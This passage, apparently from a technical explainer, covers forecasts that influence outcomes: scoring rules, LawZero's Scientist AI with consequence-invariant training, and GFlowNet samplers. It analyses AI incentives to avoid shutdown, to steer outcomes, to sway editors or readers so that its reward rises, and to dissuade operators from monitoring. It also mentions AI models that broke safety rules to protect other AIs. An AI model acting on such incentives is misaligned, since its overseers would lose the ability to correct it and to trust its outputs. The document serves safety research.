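To break the tie, the hospital would sometimes have to try each option. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every response has some chance of occurring and the responses separate the forecast from the outcome, training on the divergence gives correct forecasts that later retraining leaves unchanged. They also discuss an older method from Chen, Kash and colleagues, which divides each ordinary score by the probability of the response that occurred. If the hospital withheld care from 1% of patients, it would multiply those patients' scores by 100. Each option would then count equally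 in the expected score, no matter how rarely the hospital chose it. But the hospital would have to know the exact probabilities and sometimes withhold care that it knew would probably save a patient.

### Paying for the outcome

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome for a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. An ordinary accuracy score would reward the expert for recommending the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. For example, if the best action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, an honest forecast would earn a quadratic score of 0.25 for that action and 1 for an action that was certain to lead to a particular bad outcome.

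Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares that pay out in proportion to the utility of the outcome, so that it has a stake in the decision maker's success. Suppose a share pays $1 if a patient survives, and the marginal price rises linearly from $0 to $1 per share as the expert buys up to one share. If the patient has an 80% chance of survival with extra care, an expert who recommends it will buy 0.8 shares for $0.32 and expect a profit of $0.32. If the chance is only 10% without extra care, an expert who recommends withholding it will buy 0.1 shares and expect a profit of half a cent. The expert therefore recommends extra care, and the number of shares it buys reveals the chance of survival.

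However, the hospital learns less under such rules. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that they can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected utility, but not about other features of the outcome, such as the chance of a particular complication. Rewarding accuracy about those features would favor actions that make them easy to predict.

Boeken and colleagues get more information from the expert by assuming that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than a known amount Δ. The designer can then reward the expert with the utility of the outcome plus Δ times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The accuracy term is too small to change which option is best for the expert. In the hospital example, the chances of survival differ by 0.7, so Δ could be 0.6. If the accuracy score is one minus the squared error, an honest expert expects a reward of 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.84 =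 1.30, while one who steers the hospital away from extra care expects 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.91 = 0.65.

These rules deliberately make the predictor prefer some outcomes to others. Hudson objects that decision makers often can't specify their utility, and that the outcome might change their values or their ability to report them. The expert in the hospital example would also gain if somebody recorded deaths as survivals.

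Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when several experts may each have any kind of private information, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. A strictly proper rule must also pay experts whose information turns out to be useless. Joint scoring avoids these restrictions only if all the predictors have the same information.

### A fixed salary with audits

Chan considers forecasts of yes-or-no events where the forecast either pulls the event's probability towards itself or, when it is extreme, pushes the probability back towards 50%. For example, a confident election forecast could push the probability back towards 50% by keeping the favorite's supporters at home. The decision maker can audit the forecaster, and the expected fine grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability the event would have had without the forecast.

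Adding fines to a proper scoring rule reduces dishonest reporting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards itself. Under the Brier score, the predictor does best by reporting 76.7% if there is no fine, and 72.5% if audits impose an expected fine equal to the squared distance between its report and 70%.

Chan therefore proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary, minus any fine, with no reward for accuracy. The forecaster's best report is then 70%, which is the probability without the forecast, as with a counterfactual oracle. In Chan's model of the election, a forecast of 90% would lower a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to about 64%. Chan acknowledges that the audit implicitly assumes the original probability is known, and that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

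### What the rules require and remove

All of these rules let forecasts change outcomes, but they differ in whether the predictor gains from the change. Conditional forecasts that separate the forecast from the outcome have one correct answer for each response, so the predictor can't choose among fixed points. Divergence scoring of a single published forecast can give several fixed points the same score, in which case something other than the score has to determine which one the predictor reports.

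| Rule | What the designer needs | Incentive it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | Equally informed predictors and sufficiently detailed options | To steer the decision towards predictable outcomes | Possible lies about rejected options |
| Divergence scoring | Several outcomes for each response | To make outcomes more predictable | Ties between fixed points, and possible lies about untested options |
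| Utility plus accuracy | The utility of the outcome and the smallest gap between options | To misreport the chosen option | A stake in the outcome |
| Shares in the project | The utility of the outcome | To recommend a worse action | A stake in the outcome, and less detailed forecasts |
| Salary with audits | The probability without the forecast | To misreport that probability | Forecasts that can be wrong after publication |

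None of these proposals addresses shutdown, but two make it easier to give interrupted episodes a neutral score, meaning the score an honest forecaster expects. That expected score is always zero under joint scoring with equal knowledge and under divergence scoring, so developers can record zero for every interrupted episode, as long as interruptions neither affect the outcome nor provide information about it.

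In the accident example, an honest forecast of 70% usually led to shutdown. A predictor that reports 50% instead, against an honest rival, expects to lose 0.04 in each completed episode and nothing in an interrupted one, so it can't gain by avoiding shutdown. A predictor that knows more than its rival would still have an incentive to keep running, because it expects positive scores. An expert whose shares become worthless when the operators stop it, or a forecaster whose salary ends with the interruption, would also have an incentive to keep running.

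## Training on a fixed dataset so that consequences never count

Scoring rules for influential forecasts let a forecast's effects change its score, but are designed to cancel or redirect the resulting incentive. For its Scientist AI, LawZero would instead train a predictor only on existing records, and would never use the effects of the predictor's answers to adjust it or choose between versions of it.

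### The target and the ban

In the design that Bengio and colleagues describe, the predictor receives a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns a probability that *y* is true, written Q(y | x). Its target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior, P₀, which gives probabilities to possible worlds and to the causal laws that might govern them. Conditioning the prior on a fixed dataset D gives the target:

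P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The training loss must be zero for this posterior and positive for every other predictor. The prior and the dataset then determine one right answer to each question, although that answer may be mistaken about the world.

Much of the available text records what people said, which may not be true, so the developers would rewrite it before training to attribute each claim to its source. For example, "The bank is sound" would become "the bank's chairman said on Monday that the bank is sound", and the predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true. The developers would present only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts. This rewriting should also make the predictor less likely to imitate human motives, such as a wish to survive. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI models have broken safety rules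 to protect other AIs.

The central requirement is that training must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the real or predicted effects of deploying its answers. This applies to the loss, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explained that a system trained to reduce its errors after deployment would have an incentive to bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power. Training on imagined deployments could create the same incentive without any contact with the outside world.

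One way to implement the ban is to split the loss into a part for explaining the records and a part for forecasting the future. The forecasting part uses the beliefs learned from the records but sends no gradient back to them, so training can't select a theory of the past for the future it leads to. Bengio and colleagues have not shown that this meets their formal condition. They specify requirements for a training method but don't give a finished algorithm, even for rewriting the text.

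### Reshuffling the future

The formal condition is a symmetry over all possible worlds, each of which has a prior probability. A reshuffling, σ, replaces each world with another that has the same past, and it preserves the prior probability of every set of worlds. The past includes the dataset, anything that could have caused it and the causal laws, while published forecasts belong to the future.

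A reshuffled predictor, σQ, answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question:

(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Training is consequence-invariant if Q and σQ always have the same loss and any update from Q is as likely as the matching update from σQ. This requirement applies to the training process because a randomly initialized network will rarely have this symmetry itself.

If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, a reshuffling can swap the worlds where it lands heads with those where it lands tails, so training may not favor answers that lead to heads. But if the records show that the coin landed heads in 90 of its last 100 tosses, the same swap would change the prior probabilities of worlds with that past. The swap is then no longer a permitted reshuffling, and the predictor can forecast about a 90% chance of heads.

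The posterior always has this symmetry, and the proof takes four steps.

1. By definition, P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D).
2. The dataset is part of the past, which σ doesn't change, so D can be replaced by σD.
3. The numerator is now the prior probability of the reshuffled version of "y, x and D", and the denominator that of the reshuffled version of "x and D". Reshuffling doesn't change prior probabilities.
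4. The ratio is therefore P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D), which equals P(y | x).

Learning from past records thus can't create a preference between futures that the prior treated alike. But the prior also determines which futures count as alike, so the proof doesn't rule out a bias that was in the prior from the start.

### A random walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability that the marker will move right. The actual chance equals the forecast, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. (The inequality printed in the paper would make the chance one minus the forecast, but the argument requires the version used here.) Every forecast from 25% to 75% is a fixed point, so a predictor could steer the marker without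 publishing a false forecast. For example, it could bring the marker to position 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of 5 and 25% whenever it was right of 5.

A mirror-image reshuffling turns every step right into a step left, and every published forecast *q* into 1 − *q*. It preserves the prior because the random draws are uniform and the designers have also chosen a uniform prior over published forecasts. A predictor with this symmetry must satisfy, at every position *z*,

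Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

So its forecasts at −1 and 1 must add up to 100%.

| What the predictor does | Forecast at −1 | Forecast at 1 | Has the symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steer | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steers to 5 | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers to 0 | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| Steers to 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 25% | 75% | Yes |

The symmetry rules out steering to 5 from both sides, but it doesn't rule out steering to zero, which is its own mirror image. In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting position. Rotating the ring is now a permitted reshuffling too, so the forecast has to be the same at every position and the predictor can't steer to any particular one. The protection depends on how many equivalent alternatives a target has and on whether the predictor's questions can describe them.

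The mirror symmetry also permits a reward for making the marker more predictable. Suppose the developers ignored the ban and scored each forecast on the step that followed its publication. The expected Brier loss would be 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.1875 for a forecast of 25% or 75%, so training would reward steering. This loss passes the mirror test because any predictor would have the same average loss as its mirror image, but the explicit ban rules it out. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal condition excludes rewards for one outcome over an equally likely alternative. They leave the exact relationship between the condition and the ban for future work.

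Some priors remove even the protection for position 5. Suppose the designers' prior assigned probability 1 to the published forecasts being the ones that steer the marker to 5. The posterior would then predict exactly the steps those forecasts produce. The steering predictor would match the posterior, so it would count as consequence-invariant.

In the newspaper example, if the chance of a bank run is 20% when no forecast appears, no permitted reshuffling simply swaps a run with no run, because the two aren't equally likely. The formal condition is therefore little help in determining whether training favors one over the other, and the bank's safety depends mainly on the ban. The symmetry is also hard to use as a test for trained networks, since a tester would first have to find a reshuffling that moves the events of interest.

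### Forecasts as interventions

Under the ban, the predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, meaning a number that someone sets from outside. The newspaper can ask how likely a run would be if it published 30% (the right answer is 24.6%) or 90% (the right answer is 90%). Ordinarily, hearing that a good forecaster had said 90% would be evidence that the bank's accounts looked bad. When the number is set from outside, it can change what the predictor expects depositors to do but not what it believes about the accounts.

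Each of these questions has a single right answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose among fixed points. A separate program, the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for numbers that satisfy

q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q)

and finds 10%, 60% and 90%. It then has to choose by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the number that comes closest. For the intensive care patients in the earlier example, that is 70%, which leads to a risk of 90%.

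The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. In the example, the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast. Publishing 60% raises the log-odds by 1.79 and publishing 90% raises them by 3.58, while publishing 10% lowers them. With a limit of 1, the scaffold would publish only the 10% forecast. The rule assumes that publishing nothing is the safe default, which may not hold when people need a warning.

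This design moves deliberate influence from the predictor to the scaffold. A scaffold that picks 10% because it leads to fewer runs is steering depositors, but it follows a rule that people can read. Publishing an answer cannot affect the predictor's training loss, so the influence term in the gradient is zero. The combined system can still go wrong in a way that neither part does alone. If the scaffold searches many possible answers for one with a low predicted risk, it will tend to find answers whose risk the predictor underestimates.

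Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to any method of choosing among fixed points, because a capable system could learn to exploit it. Heitzig would instead publish the smallest range that contains every probability that could result if readers adopted all or any part of that range. For the bank, the calculation starts from the 20% chance without a forecast. Publishing 20% leads to 15.8%, publishing 15.8% leads to about 13%, and the sequence approaches 10%. The answer is therefore "10% to 20%", provided depositors react to a range no more strongly than to its endpoints.

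The range leaves out the fixed points at 60% and 90%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but for the bank it would run from 10% to 90%, so readers would learn very little from it. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, though they can do so before anyone asks a question.

Both proposals depend on accurate predictions of what would happen if a given forecast were published. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes getting such predictions as an open problem, because a newspaper that publishes a forecast of 10% never observes what would have happened if it had published 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small experiments with influential forecasts to the dataset, and they assume that the causal laws behind past events also govern future ones.

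Rubi and Johannes pointed out that historical data may fit several predictors that treat their own influence differently, and the same problem arises here. In theory, the new design solves it, because the loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior, including answers about hypothetical publications. But nobody can calculate the posterior for all those questions. The network has to generalize from the records, with help from a second network that proposes explanations, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will generalize correctly.

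### The safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, as judged by the posterior. They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss and define two quantities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

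chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem follows because the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most *C* × *R*, and an average over bands can't exceed the largest value in any band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't show that either *R* or *C* is small.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors within one network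 are likely to have common causes. If 1% of predictors underestimated this kind of harm in every conversation, the share making all the necessary errors would be at least 1%, however many messages the harm required.

A more careful version in the paper's appendix treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with about as many dimensions as there are possible questions, and assumes that only errors in a few dimensions contribute to the harm. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter and all directions are equally likely, an average of 1% of the squared error falls in those 100, and the chance that at least 10% does is below 10⁻³¹³. The paper acknowledges that dangerous errors may not be this rare if they lie in directions where a network can vary a lot without changing its loss. A general tendency to underestimate harm might be such a direction.

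The case for a small *C* relies on the ban. In the 2025 talk, Bengio compared dangerous predictors to winning strategies in the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet programs trained to win find such strategies, so rarity offers little protection once training rewards the rare behavior. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such a reward, training could favor dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations between danger and things like accuracy. A critic could reply that some of these correlations may be strong. For example, a network that predicts deceptive people well needs some model of deception.

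The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Answers that are individually acceptable could still add up to a large risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.09, and the effects accumulated, they would turn a 0.1% risk into one of about 89%. With an adequate guardrail, a predictor that matched the posterior would be safe without any assumption about *C* or *R*. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect networks that training produces on the way to the posterior. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that *R* is small. The bound also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between several predictors.

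### Records that contain earlier forecasts

Suppose the newspaper trains a predictor, publishes its forecasts for a year, and adds that year's events to the dataset for a second version. Bengio and colleagues allow this if the new events are used only as ordinary records in a new training run. The second version can't change those records, but they contain the effects of the first version's forecasts. If the first version caused bank runs by forecasting them, and the dataset leaves out the published forecasts, the second version may wrongly attribute the high rate of runs to the banks themselves. If the dataset includes the forecasts, the second version can learn how depositors react to them.

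The first version might also make the next year's events easier for its successor to predict. The authors answer that training doesn't reward this, because the first version's dataset is already fixed. That holds within a single training run, but people also choose the methods for the next one. If the newspaper keeps the training method with the lowest error on the following year's events, it favors methods whose predictors made that year more predictable. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of outer loop, with time steps instead of years.

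The paper's definition of consequence-invariant training rules out such a loop, since it does not allow deployment outcomes to affect which predictors are selected later. This rule would be hard to follow in practice, because developers normally judge a forecasting method by how accurate its forecasts were. If the newspaper compared methods only on older records, it might keep one that no longer works well.

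### Learning without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post about the 2025 version of the plan, doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design answers part of this objection by treating the predictor's answers as causes of future events. A predictor that ignored the effects of its answers would be wrong about the bank whenever depositors read the newspaper. But the predictor still can't learn from the effects of its current answers until the next training run, so its forecasts may become outdated.

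The post also argues that a system can't learn causes from passive data without making assumptions or taking actions. For example, if runs tend to follow gloomy forecasts, the forecasts may cause the runs, or bad accounts may cause both. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on such descriptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

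In the Scientist AI plan, the dataset would include the results of past experiments as well as descriptions. The scaffold or human researchers could also collect more data, but the predictor itself would have no drive to do so. If two theories fit the records equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues expect it to average over them rather than seek an experiment to decide between them. According to the post, such a system will always lag behind AIs that can explore. If so, the predictor could still be harmless, but it might be a poor guardrail for a more capable agent.

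These disputes remain mostly theoretical. None of the publications on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 included an experiment on consequence-invariant training. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system will first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems. *AI Safety* treats the design as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

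### What the design implies for shutdown

A predictor that met these requirements would get no reward in training for staying switched on. Its training uses only outcomes already in the dataset, so an interruption after deployment can't make it lose a score. No answer earns credit for the accuracy of later ones either. In the accident example, this predictor would therefore have no incentive to understate the 70% risk to avoid shutdown.

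The design also gives the predictor no memory between questions. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for the predictor to pursue a plan across many answers to avoid shutdown. The scaffold may include earlier questions in the context it supplies, and a network with fixed parameters can follow the same policy every time without remembering that it did so before.

Shutdowns can still distort the next dataset, as they did when operators smelled smoke and switched off the data collection. The posterior that Bengio and colleagues define depends on which observations entered the dataset as well as on their content. A predictor with information about when and why the operators stopped collecting data could therefore correct for the missing weeks.

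These arguments apply only to the predictor. A scaffold could use the predictor's forecasts to run an agent that has to complete a task, and that agent might have reasons to avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues therefore list the harms that designers could set the guardrail to prevent, and include people losing the ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The guardrail would then withhold answers that it predicted would make this loss much more likely, including answers that might persuade operators to stop monitoring the system.

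## Sampling explanations in proportion to reward

The Scientist AI's predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior that nobody can calculate exactly, so a second network proposes explanations for it to use. Developers have to train this network too, and if its reward depended on how people reacted to its explanations, training could bring back the influence incentive that LawZero had removed from the predictor.

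### Too many explanations to sum over

Suppose one bank has suffered a run, and the newspaper asks how likely a neighboring bank is to suffer one. A Bayesian predictor works out the chance of a second run under each explanation of the first, then averages these chances, weighting each by the explanation's posterior probability. The posterior is proportional to the explanation's prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the first run under that explanation. Suppose the first run has only three possible explanations.

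| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak accounts alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 10% |
| False rumor alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 60% |

The forecast is 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 60% = 30%.

Real questions have too many possible explanations to check each one. If an explanation is a diagram of which variables cause which others, with no loops, there are 29,281 possible diagrams for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of sampling methods, moves between explanations in small steps and can spend a very long time near one good explanation before reaching another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes amortized inference, in which developers train a network once to sample directly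 from the posterior, so the system doesn't have to repeat the search for every question.

### Building an explanation piece by piece

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample objects with probability proportional to a reward. A team that included Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2021 to find varied molecules that might bind to a protein. The network builds each object piece by piece. To explain the bank run, it starts with a blank explanation, adds "weak accounts" or "false rumor", and then either stops or adds the other piece.

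The reward of each finished explanation is its prior times its likelihood, multiplied by 100 for convenience. This gives 6 for "weak accounts alone", 3 for "false rumor alone" and 1 for "both". We can picture these rewards as ten liters of water that flow out of the blank explanation, with each finished explanation receiving as many liters as its reward. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, state the rule that the amount entering each partial explanation must equal the amount leaving it. If half of the liter for "both" arrives by each of its two routes, 6.5 liters pass through "weak accounts" and 3.5 through "false rumor".

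The network chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow. It adds "weak accounts" first with probability 0.65 and then the rumor with probability 0.5/6.5, or 1/13, so this route has a probability of 0.05. The route that starts with the rumor also has a probability of 0.05, so "both" comes up 10% of the time.

The most widely used way to train such a network is the trajectory-balance loss. For a single path τ, it is

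L(τ) = ( ln [ Z × ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / ( R(x) × ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ) ] )²

- τ is a complete path from the blank explanation, s₀, to a finished explanation, x.
- sₜ is the partial explanation after t steps, and ∏ means multiplying over all the steps.
- P_F is the probability that the network takes a given step forward.
- P_B is the probability of a given step backward, or how likely it is that a particular piece was the last one added. Developers can fix it in advance, for example by giving every piece an equal chance.
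- R(x) is the reward of the finished explanation.
- Z is the network's estimate of the total reward of all explanations, which it learns along with P_F.

For the route to "both" that starts with weak accounts, the fraction is 10 × 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the loss is zero. *Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the loss, found that it trained networks faster than earlier losses because it gives every step on a path immediate credit for the final reward. But long paths can make the gradient noisier. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that once P_B is fixed, the loss has a single global minimum, where the samples follow the target distribution.

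Multiplying all the rewards by the same number, such as 100, doesn't change how often each explanation is sampled, because Z is multiplied by that number too. Developers can therefore use prior times likelihood as the reward and sample from the posterior without calculating Z.

However, the network can have a loss of zero on every path it tries and still sample explanations in the wrong proportions. If it never proposed "both", it could propose weak accounts two thirds of the time and the rumor one third, with Z = 9, and its loss on every path it took would be zero. Developers usually add some random choices during training to find what the network has missed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and suggests giving the network all existing scientific theories to evaluate. The network could still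 overlook a theory that nobody has thought of.

### Matching and maximizing

In the example, a GFlowNet proposes the three explanations with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network that maximized reward would always propose the most probable one, weak accounts, and the forecast of a second run would fall from 30% to 10%. A guardrail with a 20% threshold would then fail to trigger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives this kind of failure as its main safety reason for sampling in proportion to reward. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the system should report the average risk rather than arbitrarily choose one explanation.

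Matching and maximizing differ in degree. Raising every reward to a power β before training moves the sampler gradually from matching toward maximizing as β increases.

| Power β | Weak accounts alone | False rumor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

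Researchers who want good molecules raise the reward to high powers. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) trained molecule samplers with powers of 4, 8, 10 and 16. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that such changes can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. It also warns that a system asked for plans might behave much like a reward maximizer if it samples the most probable ones.

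For a posterior, Bayes' rule fixes the power at one. With a lot of data, the samples can still become as lopsided as in the table's last row, but then the evidence justifies the imbalance.

### Reinforcement learning under another name

A skeptic could object that training a network to choose steps according to a reward is reinforcement learning. The objection has a mathematical basis. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The paper that introduced GFlowNets had already shown that this method produces the same sampler as a GFlowNet when there is only one way to build each object.

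When several paths lead to the same object, the ordinary version counts the object once for each path. The four paths in the bank example would have weights of 6, 3, 1 and 1, so "both" would come up 2/11 of the time, or 18% instead of 10%. Tiapkin and colleagues correct this by adding ln P_B to the agent's reward at each step, which halves the weight of each path to "both". They prove that with ln R(x) as the final reward and λ = 1, the best policy is exactly the GFlowNet's. Deleu and colleagues extend the correction to rewards that arrive along the way, and prove that several GFlowNet losses equal established reinforcement learning losses up to a constant factor.

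Experiments support the equivalence. Deleu and colleagues compared trajectory balance with its counterpart, Path Consistency Learning, on three tasks, including sampling from the posterior over causal diagrams of five variables. The two methods performed similarly over 20 runs each. On a larger task, building evolutionary trees for six sets of species, they measured the correlation between a tree's reward and the logarithm of the network's probability of producing it. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 for trajectory balance and from 0.61 to 0.97 for Path Consistency Learning, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.04 on the same data. In Tiapkin and colleagues' molecule tests, an adapted reinforcement learning algorithm matched the rewards better than trajectory balance did and found more distinct groups of good molecules.

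The skeptic is therefore right that GFlowNets are a form of reinforcement learning. But *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) points out that these equivalences concern the entropy-regularized objective, which differs from the standard reinforcement learning objective. The equivalences don't imply that a GFlowNet will always pick the explanation with the highest reward.

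*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead distinguishes the Scientist AI from a reinforcement learning agent by what can affect its reward. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so it can't raise its reward by changing the world, as a reinforcement learning agent usually does. This distinction holds despite the equivalence because it doesn't depend on which algorithm the developers use.

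### When the samples can change the reward

Tiapkin and colleagues and Deleu and colleagues assume that the rewards are fixed, so neither paper analyzes a sampler that can change them. The consequences can be derived from a formula that Tiapkin and colleagues prove. Let q be the probabilities with which the sampler takes each path, and let Z now be the true total reward. The entropy-regularized objective, also called the variational objective, is

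V = ln Z − D(q, target)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when explanations are sampled in proportion to their rewards. The highest possible value of V is therefore ln Z. While the rewards are fixed, ln Z is a constant that has no effect on training, so the two approaches produce the same sampler.

Suppose instead that an editor sets the rewards, and that one version of the sampler has gained the editor's favor, so the editor now gives every explanation twice the reward.

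| Rewards | Best sampling probabilities | Highest variational objective | Lowest balance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0 |
| 12, 6, 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | ln 20 ≈ 3.00 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | ln 15 ≈ 2.71 | 0 |

The samplers in the first two rows behave identically. If developers keep the version with the higher variational objective, they keep the one that got the editor to raise the rewards. If they compare balance losses, the increase makes no difference, because the learned estimate of Z rises from 10 to 20 and cancels it. So two training methods that give the same answers under fixed rewards can create different incentives once the rewards can change.

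The balance loss gives no such protection when an explanation raises its own reward. In the last row, the "both" explanation persuades the editor to give it 6 points instead of 1, so its share of the samples rises from 10% to 40%. Training on either objective would produce this result, since each objective trains the model to sample explanations in proportion to whatever reward the editor records.

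An imperfect network could also lower its balance loss by making the rewards easier to match. If it proposed the three explanations equally often, its average loss would be at least 0.54 when the rewards were 6, 3 and 1, but could be zero if the editor came to like all three equally. Selecting versions of the network by their balance loss could therefore favor one that made the editor indifferent between the explanations.

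The dark room problem also recurs with the variational objective. If the reward is prior times likelihood, Z is the probability of the data and V is negative free energy. A sampler that could choose its data would therefore raise V by choosing data that were easy to predict.

Interruption has a similar effect here as with proper scoring rules. Suppose training records a zero for an interrupted episode. With rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a sampler can achieve a V of at most 2.30, so it does better by finishing. With the original rewards of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, it can achieve at most −2.30, so it does better if it is interrupted. Both sets of rewards give the same posterior. A sampler that has reached zero balance loss gains nothing from finishing or from being interrupted.

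Developers could remove the incentive from the variational objective by scoring only the shortfall, ln Z − V, just as a scoring rule can penalize a forecaster only for error. But that requires knowing Z, the sum that was too large to calculate. Training with the balance loss produces an estimate of Z instead.

### Errors in a learned reward

Even if people can't change the reward, the sampler may find mistakes in it. Calculating a likelihood can involve summing over many unobserved details, so the Scientist AI would estimate some likelihoods with a neural network. In Tiapkin and colleagues' molecule tests, the reward also came from a neural network, which predicted how well each molecule would bind. A sampler trained on such a reward learns to sample in proportion to the network's estimates, including the wrong ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how optimizing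 against an overconfident model can uncover "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

Matching can be even more vulnerable to such errors than maximizing. If we add a million bad explanations to the three for the bank run, and each bad one deserves a reward of one millionth, the bad ones should together make up about 9% of the samples. But if the learned reward is mistakenly 0.1 for a thousand of them, that thousand will make up about 90% of the samples, while a maximizer will still choose weak accounts. Raising the reward to a high power causes the opposite problem, because it magnifies errors about the best candidates. At a power of 16, overestimating a molecule's reward by a factor of two makes it 65,536 times as common as it should be, relative to the others.

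The 2025 plan would use a learned reward to choose scientific experiments. The more an experiment was expected to reveal about which theory is right, the more often a GFlowNet would propose it. Calculating this expected information for every experiment would be too slow, so a separate network would learn to estimate it from simulations. In each simulation, the system would propose an experiment, sample a theory from the posterior, sample a result that the theory predicts, and calculate how much that result would reveal.

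An overrated experiment would waste time, but running it would expose the mistake. The plan treats experiments that tamper with the source of the information as a greater concern. It would exclude them from consideration and use the Scientist AI as a guardrail to reject dangerous proposals.

### Rewards for usefulness or approval

Developers might also want explanations that people find helpful. Suppose the newspaper multiplies each reward by a reader rating, and readers rate the dramatic story with both causes 20 times as highly as the others. The rewards become 6, 3 and 20, so that story makes up 69% of the samples. The forecast of a second run rises from 30% to about 50%, although there is no new evidence about either bank. If some explanations can also change what readers like, training will make those explanations more common, as it did with the editor.

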